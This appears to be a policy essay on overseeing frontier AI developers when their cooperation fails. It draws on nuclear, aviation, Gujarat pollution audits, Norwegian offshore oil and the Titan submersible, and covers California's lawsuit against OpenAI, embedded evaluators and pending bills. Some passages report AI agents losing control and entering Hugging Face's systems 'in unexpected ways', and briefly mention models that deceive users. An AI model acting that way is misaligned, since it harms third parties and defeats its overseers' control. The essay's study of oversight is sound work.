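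OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. These statements do not address the allegation about the subpoenas. A company might reasonably need more than seven weeks to answer a broad demand for documents, and the court may learn whether OpenAI was slow or unwilling to comply.

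The size of the civil penalties is uncertain. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to each customer as separate violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and he wants the court to order the company to change them. That order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since it might let a judge decide how the company tests its models.

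OpenAI gave investigators the figure of 80, and it soon became the most quoted number in a lawsuit against the company. Other developers will notice, and their lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents, or not to share the total. Bonta can fairly say that he sued because of what OpenAI did and what it withheld, and a regulator that ignored incomplete answers would encourage more of them. Scholz's model of enforcement suggests that the state can limit the damage to cooperation by visibly treating more forthcoming companies better. SB 53 gives the state no formal way to do that, although the attorney general can choose whom to sue and what to ask for.

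### The dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October, while the subpoena was outstanding, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The company accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

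The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than a confidentiality policy allows while doing work the company asked for, particularly if nobody has made clear what an outside evaluator may see. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the policy, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, and the company holds most of that evidence.

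SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their account is right. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but METR is a private organisation and is none of these. Employees may therefore lack legal protection if they take a concern to an outside evaluator instead of the state, even though the evaluator is probably better able to understand it.

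In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged the remaining staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That is plausible and fits the state's later allegation about employees, but neither the letter nor the allegation provides a measurement of the effect. There seems to be no public evidence of how many people have since kept a concern to themselves, or of whether METR now learns less from OpenAI than before. Such a change would be hard to see from outside, because METR could keep its formal access and still lose informal help, such as an engineer telling it which logs are worth reading.

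## What regulators can use when cooperation fails

A regulator that cannot rely on a firm to volunteer information can station inspectors at its plant, punish false answers, withhold a licence until the firm proves its case, reward insiders who provide information, or send in outside auditors. None of these methods depends on the firm's goodwill, but the firm still controls much of what inspectors and auditors see.

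### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC has stationed inspectors at US nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The operator has to give these resident inspectors office space and prompt access to the site, and its staff are not allowed to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. A resident inspector can see how long a faulty pump goes unrepaired and whether the night shift follows procedures, and can hear workers' concerns.

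Resident inspectors are expensive because the regulator needs full-time staff at every site. They also spend years among the people they inspect, so the NRC limits how long they can stay at one plant to guard against capture.

Resident inspectors still depend on the operator for anything they cannot see. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating into its reactor lid, yet GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections there had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. Tokyo Electric Power's tsunami estimate was a calculation, so an inspector walking around Fukushima Daiichi would have found it only by knowing to ask for it.

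### Penalties for false or missing information

A law can require firms to give regulators accurate information, including information the regulators haven't asked for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* applies to companies that package and transport radioactive material, and the rule for reactors is almost the same. Information a company gives the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". If the company identifies information as having a significant implication for public safety, it must also notify the NRC within two working days.

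A company breaks the NRC's notification rule only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant. If an engineer has a worrying suspicion and managers never decide whether it matters, the rule doesn't require the company to report it. This gives firms another reason to avoid finding out whether a problem is serious. But if the NRC punished firms for every unreported fact that later proved important, they would protect themselves by reporting everything, and its staff would have to search for the serious warnings among many trivial ones.

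Such duties are easy to enact, but they deter lying only if the truth is reasonably likely to come out. Suppose a false statement saves a firm $20 million and has a 5% chance of discovery. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable. Boeing's criminal fine only matched what it had expected to save, and a fine of that size would deter only a company certain of being caught. The full settlement was about ten times as large, enough to deter a company that put its chance of being caught above about 10%.

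### Making the firm prove its case first

A regulator ordinarily needs evidence to stop a firm, but a licensing requirement makes the firm provide evidence before it can start. A firm that withholds information therefore delays its own product. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, gives medicines as an example, since companies must put them through clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. But the company still runs the trials and reports the results, and Eli Lilly got Oraflex approved without disclosing deaths overseas.

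Licensing also delays useful products, and the delay grows if the regulator has too few staff. Some proposals avoid this by letting the firm proceed if the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework proposed by OpenAI, in which government testers would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. They could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the agency's capacity allowed.

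Suppose five developers each release six models a year and the agency can evaluate only 20. Under a deadline, ten models would reach the public without a completed evaluation, whereas a licence requirement would make those ten wait. Their developers would then have a reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget, though they could also lobby for easier tests.

### Paying and protecting insiders

Employees can reveal things that an inspector would not know to ask about. The best evidence that rewards encourage them to come forward comes from research on fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where insiders who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in industries where such claims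 were not generally available.

The difference could partly reflect other features of health care, but it is large. Protection also matters because, in 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they had been fired, quit under duress or lost significant responsibilities.

Whistleblower rewards are also used in safety regulation. In 2021 the US road safety agency paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were slow to recall cars with defective engines. He received 30% of the $81 million the agency had collected, the maximum share allowed. The law generally denies awards to staff who bypass their company's protected reporting channel without good reason, which limits how much rewards weaken internal reporting.

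A whistleblower award based on a fine pays nothing for reporting a hazard that breaks no rule. It may also be too small to matter. California's SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers, but if it gave them 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation, the award would be $300,000, probably less than a senior researcher at a leading AI developer earns in a year.

### The Gujarat experiment

Outside auditors can cover far more sites than a regulator's own staff, but the firm usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the firm does neither. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about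 $480 on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. For two years, 240 of them kept the old system. The researchers changed it for the other 233 in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
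- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat fee of about $900 in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. In a sample of plants, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

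The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

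The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall in pollution, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Because they introduced the reforms as a package, they could not say how much each part contributed, though auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began. They also warned that the effect could fade over time if the engineers who repeat the readings began to collude with auditors.

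### From chimney smoke to rare disasters

A regulator cannot easily pay auditors for accuracy when they estimate the chance that a reactor will melt down next year, because a second team can't check the estimate by measuring again, as it could in Gujarat. If one auditor puts the chance at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100,000, a year without an accident won't show who was right.

Random checks also work better on auditors with many clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. If it lied about all 15 and each had a one-in-five chance of a second visit, the team had about a 4% chance of escaping every check. At the same rate of checks, an auditor whose only client was one large AI developer would have an 80% chance of escaping. The Gujarat researchers noted that where a client's business takes a lot of work to learn, an auditor may need to stay longer than a year,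 which gives auditor and client more time to become close.

Parts of the design could still apply. Whatever the hazard, a regulator can choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund. It can also have a second team repeat the factual parts of an audit, such as checking whether a maintenance record is genuine or a list of incidents is complete. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For a rare hazard, a regulator could plant a harmless fault in a system and see whether the auditor finds it.

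### Whether more inspection silences firms

The available evidence mostly suggests that firms volunteer more information when inspectors visit more often, rather than deciding that they have done enough and stopping. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict.

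However, the facilities were disclosing violations that an inspector might have found anyway. There seems to be no comparable study of whether inspections affect reports of events an inspector would be unlikely to discover, such as a near miss known only to the night shift. How a regulator gets tougher also matters, as the crackdown on mines in New South Wales showed.

More inspection can also achieve little if inspectors do not know where to look. Alongside their audit experiment, the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at some Gujarat plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they reported that compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that a given number of inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the plants were chosen at random.

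### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on AI safety. It commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor and the board of directors provide the other two layers.

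President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". It is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
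| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An auditor who can see training logs might catch such behaviour before a victim does. But each company will hire its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. An AI auditor may value its reputation more than a small pollution auditor does, but it will also have very few potential clients, so it will have more to lose by offending one.

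Two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups had urged Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Hatheway adds that outside auditors often need data and computing power that AI companies control. She says nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in the private sector, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight there. A law could require audits before enough people are trained to carry them out.

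### Amodei's plan and the evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to resident inspectors. He called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

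In October, Anthropic began giving six staff from the evaluation group METR company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

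Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and pacing the development of the most capable models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a stronger one.

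This plan would help with two problems that California's law leaves open. Evaluators inside a company could learn about a model before its release and would not have to wait for managers to decide an incident was serious enough to report. But they would have to know which of thousands of internal documents mattered. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

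### Trade secrets and capture

METR's staff cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The fear is reasonable, since a training method that explains why a model deceives its users could also be what a rival most wants to copy. But if Anthropic decides what counts as a secret, it can also withhold something embarrassing. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly is only a partial check, because readers would learn of a disagreement but not who is right.

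Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, and CNA cites a Reuters report that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but argues that neither company has given them fully employee-like access. He also doubts that anyone can write a risk report requirement that companies can't game. He thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one document for California's law and another "for real". A government evaluator with a legal right of entry would be harder to exclude, but it would still need staff who understand what they are reading.

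Others accuse Amodei of regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that phrase for the November plan, Axios reported. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn the same accusation before. The plan could favour large companies, because hosting evaluators and writing risk assessments would take a bigger share of a small developer's budget. But a wait before using a much stronger model for research would first restrict the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. The wait could still benefit Anthropic if rivals also had to wait when they caught up. The accusation would be more convincing if the final law covered small developers whose models pose little danger, or if Anthropic helped choose the evaluators for everyone else.

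Some critics think the plan asks too little of AI companies. Representative Greg Casar wants to prohibit any AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Evaluators are of limited use if they find a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

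| Proposal | Main way of checking developers |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, so a developer that withheld information would risk delaying its own model. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the White House denies that it approves AI releases.

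The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials would have to learn of the danger before they could use that power, and evaluators inside the company could tell them. The draft would also make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

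Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In its July version, which Trahan has since revised, a new Commerce official would license independent organisations to verify developers' work, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A licence gives auditors something to lose if they are careless. The threat of decertification was meant to do the same in Gujarat, but it achieved little until someone began retaking the auditors' readings.

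None of the three is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the party has not settled on an approach, and incoming committee leaders are already competing for control of the subject.

### Whether substitutes can replace cooperation

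Regulators have reason to use these tools to complement cooperation, because inspectors and auditors work better when someone tells them where to look. Ziosi and colleagues argue for this combination in AI, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies verifying it. The study of the Audit Policy suggests that cooperation and these tools can also strengthen each other.

One argument against relying on voluntary cooperation is that it can displace stronger powers. The NRC cut back its own inspections of plant management because the nuclear industry's institute was doing similar work, and sources at AI companies have said the companies cooperate with government testing partly to head off harsher measures. Gujarat also shows that a regulator can get accurate information without a firm's goodwill. Plants there were no more willing to admit problems than before, but auditors no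 longer depended on them for work. Where a hazard is easy to measure and inspectors can reach it, a regulator may need little cooperation from the firm beyond access to the site.

Hazards that nobody has thought to measure are harder to find without the firm's help. Suppose an AI developer has 10,000 activity logs, one of which records a dangerous incident, and an auditor has time to read 500. If the auditor picks logs at random, the chance of finding the incident is 5%. If an engineer honestly narrows the search to 1,000 logs that include it, the chance rises to 50%. If the engineer points the auditor to the wrong 1,000, the chance falls to zero.

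An auditor can guard against this by following the engineer's advice for 400 logs and choosing the other 100 at random from the full set. With honest advice, the chance of finding the incident is still about 40%. If the company is hiding 100 such incidents instead of one, the auditor has about a 63% chance of finding at least one in the random logs alone, and would then know not to trust the advice.

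## Why the damage differs between industries

Losing a firm's cooperation does much less damage when the regulator's inspectors already work at the site and can shut it down than when only the firm can see the hazard. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes one of the stronger arrangements, in which US nuclear plants must report every potentially dangerous event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then warns the other operators.

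The table compares five industries on what a regulator can still use when goodwill runs out.

| Industry | Power to stop operations | Outsiders on site | Measure of danger | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | NRC can order a shutdown | Resident inspectors | Compulsory event reports | GAO, Sabel and colleagues |
| Aviation (US) | FAA can ground an aircraft type | Inspectors on committees that review staff reports | Staff reports, flight recordings | FAA, House Transportation Committee |
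| Offshore oil (Norway) | Regulator can halt production | Visiting auditors, and safety representatives whom workers elect | Yearly risk figures that all sides accept | Le Coze and Journé |
| Driverless cars (California) | State can suspend permits | None, but crashes happen on public streets | Compulsory crash reports | Luu, U.S. Attorney's Office |
| Frontier AI | European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU, but there is no general US power | Six METR staff at Anthropic, by invitation | None agreed | EU AI Act, Lennett, CNA, IBTimes UK |

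A regulator that can stop operations may still do so too late, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Governments can also improvise when they lack a power, as the US did in June 2026 by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models.

### Numbers, rivalry and speed

The number of firms matters because when one stops sharing information, a regulator with many others loses less of the total and can still use them for comparison. If every firm supplied the same amount, the FAA would lose less than 0.4% of its information if one of the 262 US operators with voluntary aviation reporting programmes stopped sharing, whereas the government would lose a fifth if one of the five major US AI developers did. Norwegian oil is even more concentrated, with one company, Equinor, responsible for over 70% of the country's petroleum activity, according to Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019).

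Firms have more reason to keep each other honest when one firm's failure hurts them all. Nuclear utilities set up their own inspectorate for this reason. In Havtil's *Honestly speaking*, Anne Myhrvold, then head of Norway's petroleum regulator, warned that one company's disregard for the system could harm the whole industry. The effect seems weaker for driverless cars. When California suspended Cruise's permits, its rival Waymo kept its own. California has likewise sued only one AI developer, OpenAI.

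Regulators usually try to find out what a firm knows, but Sabel and colleagues point out that in industries with fast-changing technology, where several companies combine new parts, nobody may know about a hazard yet. In some General Motors cars, faulty ignition switches turned off airbags that otherwise worked as intended, just as the cars were crashing. A law passed in 2000 already required carmakers to report defects, injuries and deaths, but faults in the company's own system for detecting errors delayed the discovery by a decade. A subpoena cannot reveal a hazard that nobody knows about, so when cooperation ends in a fast-moving industry, the regulator mainly loses the chance to investigate jointly with the firm.

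Regulators can build expertise, though it takes time. Norway had little expertise in oil when companies found it in the North Sea in 1969, and had to rely on multinationals. *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet* (Haugen, Bye and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation for the Norwegian government, found that people across the industry considered the regulator's staff competent, especially on major accidents. Expertise and power do not always go together. The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but cannot require companies to provide a model, while the FAA could refuse to certify the 737 MAX but had few engineers to examine it.

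Firms also differ in how easily they can leave a regulator's jurisdiction. Nobody can move a reactor or an oil field. A driverless car company can move its fleet to another state, but this also moves the danger to pedestrians there. An AI developer can withhold a model from one country, as happened in Britain in September 2026, but someone elsewhere may still use the model for cyberattacks that harm people in that country.

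### How Norway's offshore regime works

Norway bases safety regulation on trust more than most countries do. Its regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), was called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024. Havtil's director general, Knudsen (2025), counted 92 producing fields, 102 fixed and mobile facilities and 25,000 offshore workers.

Until 1985 government inspectors worked from checklists and approved what companies did. Several accidents discredited this approach, above all the 1980 capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland platform, which killed 123 people. The rules now mostly set goals. Each company decides how to meet them and checks its own work, and Havtil examines the company's system for doing so.

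In the book that Le Coze and Journé edited, the sociologist Ulla Forseth explains that Havtil prefers dialogue to punishment but refuses to propose solutions, because doing so would take over part of the company's responsibility. Some managers wanted freer discussions, where they could raise a problem without it coming up in a later audit. A safety representative admitted to "window dressing" before the regulator's visits.

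Unions are the third party, and they meet employers and officials in standing forums to discuss rules and risks. Workers also elect safety representatives, who can, without suffering financially, halt a job that puts lives in immediate danger. Unlike the consumer or environmental groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's version of tripartism, union members are on the platform every day and can notice things that never reach the regulator's files.

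Companies, unions and the regulator have often quarrelled. Around 2000, after a period of cost-cutting, companies claimed that safety had never been better, while unions said it was getting worse. The regulator backed the unions. The three then worked with researchers to develop a yearly set of risk figures, so that they would be using the same facts even when they disagreed.

Havtil's latest figures, published in March 2026, include 34 offshore near misses in 2025 that could have become major accidents, excluding helicopter incidents. The annual number has been stable since 2013. The backlog of preventive maintenance on permanent facilities nearly doubled in a year. Havtil also surveys workers every two years, and in 2025 more than 40% of respondents thought inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. Havtil can use the survey to check the figures companies supply, because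 workers would know about broken equipment even if their firm understated its backlog.

### What the Auditor General found

After oil prices fell in 2014, unions thought the regulator was giving them too little support against cost-cutting and asked for it to be audited. The Office of the Auditor General examined four sites or incidents, mainly between 2013 and 2017, and concluded that the regulator had trusted companies too much.

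The worst case was Goliat, an Arctic oil platform run by the Italian company Eni. Inspectors had repeatedly found poor control of things that could ignite leaking gas. In January 2016 the regulator let Eni start using the platform on condition that it finished specified safety work. Equinor, a partner in the field, reviewed the platform and found it very unclear how much work remained, but the regulator never asked for its report. Eni claimed to have fixed serious breaches when it had not. The regulator halted production in autumn 2017, after a whistleblower's report about the electrical system led it to inspect again.

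At the Mongstad refinery and gas plant, the regulator knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 it nevertheless audited Equinor's maintenance system on paper without checking the equipment. Equinor knew more about the problems than it told the auditors, and a serious gas leak followed later that year.

The regulator had stronger powers than it used. In the years under review it halted operations once and never imposed a fine. Equinor had five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 that shared many underlying causes. In one of them, in May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas escaped from a well in the Gullfaks field. Sabel and colleagues write that the result would have been catastrophic if a favourable wind had not dispersed the gas.

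The minister responsible replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the industry, which is a fair objection to treating them as an average. But the Office answered that the regulator had watched these sites more closely than most, which makes it harder to blame the failures on lack of attention. The Office also found that the regulator generally followed up incidents and whistleblowing reports well, so its weakness was more in checking what companies told it than in hearing about problems. The Office noted that Norway had not had a major petroleum accident in the regulator's area since 1985.

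### More checking, without giving up on trust

Myhrvold accepted much of the criticism but defended the model. "Unless we as the regulator can rely on the companies, the model will collapse," she said in Havtil's journal. The regulator kept its emphasis on dialogue, but it began to demand better proof that companies had fixed breaches and to check some of the fixes itself.

Norway's Auditor General's office followed up three years later and closed the case (Riksrevisjonen, 2022). The regulator had issued 28 orders in 2021, compared with 8 in 2017, and recorded breaches had risen from 259 to 463. Some of the increase came from an unusual number of serious incidents in 2021, and from inspectors recording as breaches what they would previously have called points for improvement.

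Haugen and colleagues interviewed more than 50 people from the industry and agreed that the regulator had become stricter. One company had left a breach unresolved for years, then found a solution once it received a formal order. But the regulator also spent less time discussing its findings with companies after an audit. That could make it harder for companies to understand a breach, which matters when the rules set goals and let companies choose how to meet them.

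It is unclear whether Norway became safer. Haugen and colleagues found that safety indicators were stable or, in some areas, slightly worse, and could not separate the regulator's influence from other factors. There is no sign that tougher enforcement deterred whistleblowers, whose reports rose from 43 in 2020 to 61 in 2021, though an anonymous reporting channel opened in late 2019 and may explain some of the rise. The figures also do not show whether managers became less frank.

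The regulator went further in 2025, when it issued more orders than it had for many years and responded to high chemical exposures with a stop order and a police report, according to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025*.

### A submersible that nobody certified

The American company OceanGate had much less contact with regulators. Its submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, who had designed the vessel and was piloting it.

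After a two-year investigation, a Coast Guard board concluded that the deaths aboard the Titan submersible were preventable. It mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, as Sea Technology's *USCG Report* summarises. OceanGate's CEO, Stockton Rush, had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. The board found that OceanGate had used intimidation, its good reputation and US regulatory allowances for scientific work to escape scrutiny. The company took paying customers into international waters and called them "mission specialists" instead of passengers.

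No independent body had certified the carbon-fibre hull of OceanGate's submersible, so no outside engineer had the chance to reject it. Inspectors would also have struggled to judge the hull by looking at it. The most important clues were structural anomalies from earlier dives, which OceanGate did not investigate, and the way the company stored the vessel between seasons, which probably weakened it. PortNews reports both, along with a workplace culture that suppressed safety concerns. A regulator would have needed the company's dive data and someone willing to explain it.

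People inside and outside OceanGate saw the danger. According to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025), Rush received repeated warnings. In 2018 David Lochridge, whom the company had dismissed as director of marine operations, complained to the federal workplace safety agency. OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. Most of the warnings about Titan went to Rush, who had built it. At Goliat, by contrast, a whistleblower's report led to a halt in production because it reached a regulator that could inspect the platform and shut it down.

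Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation into the loss of OceanGate's Titan, called for stronger oversight and for "clear options" for operators whose ideas do not fit the existing rules (World Ports' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025)). Such options matter because an inventor with no workable route to approval has more reason to avoid the regulator. The board made 17 recommendations, including some on coordination between federal agencies and gaps in international policy.

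The submersible Titan was a single experimental vessel, so it is weak evidence of how often firms escape oversight. It still illustrates the risk of exempting research from safety rules, as the EU's AI Act largely does, though researchers need some room to experiment.

### Should AI copy aviation or nuclear power?

People who want AI to copy these industries usually mean their reporting systems. Some of the conditions that support those systems already exist in AI. Agents can leave detailed logs of what they did, if the developer keeps them. Air crash investigators cannot repeat a flight with the same crew and aircraft, but AI testers can rerun an incident many times, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

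A legislature could require AI developers to report any unauthorised escape from a test, even if it hurt nobody, and require a public body to warn other developers, as the NRC does with reactors. It could give regulators the power to stop a training run, or place inspectors inside companies, as some of the bills in Congress would. It could also let staff elect a safety representative with the right to halt dangerous work, as Norway does.

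Aviation's immunity for people who report mistakes would be hard to copy in AI research. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it controls their licences. AI researchers have no licence, and many will be more afraid of their employer than of the state. A law would therefore have to restrain the employer, for example by protecting a researcher who shares a safety concern with an approved outside evaluator. Disputes over this kind of protection interrupted pilots' reporting at four US airlines.

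AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger, and a legislature cannot create one just by passing a law. Havtil grades gas leaks by how many kilograms escape each second, so leaks on different platforms can be compared. "Loss of control" of an AI agent can mean anything from opening a forbidden website to attacking another company. Until researchers know which small incidents tend to precede serious ones, a regulator could collect thousands of reports and still not know whether the danger is rising.

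Nuclear power had two further advantages. When US utilities set up their institute, most had a region to themselves, so they could tell each other about their failures without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from evaluators it invites. Reactors also change slowly, so a warning about a badly adjusted valve can stay useful for decades, while a warning about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

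Neither nuclear power nor aviation is a model of openness, even though the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors and compulsory reporting, and Boeing worked under one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of passing warnings on to every operator is probably the most useful one for the AI industry to borrow, because it does not require rivals to trust each other.

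### Whether a few big developers are easier to watch

AI should be easier to oversee in some ways than a scattered industry because it has few major developers. A regulator with 30 people could station six at each of the five major US developers. Stationed one per facility, the same 30 people would cover fewer than a third of Norway's 102 offshore facilities. Having few companies also suits the confidential safety meetings that Etienne studied.

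Outsiders can do some of the oversight of AI. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and researchers around the world do so without asking its developer. Nobody outside OceanGate could test Titan's hull, and a passenger cannot inspect an airliner's flight software. Victims may also notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. An AI developer may find it harder than an oil company would to hide dangers that show up in ordinary use.

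This argument is much weaker for models that a developer uses only internally, and for abilities that its filters hide from customers. Each firm is also harder to confront when an industry has few of them. Norway depends on Equinor for most of its petroleum, and the country's regulator was slow to use its power to punish the company. A government that relies on five developers for its cyber defences could also be tempted to delay punishing them.
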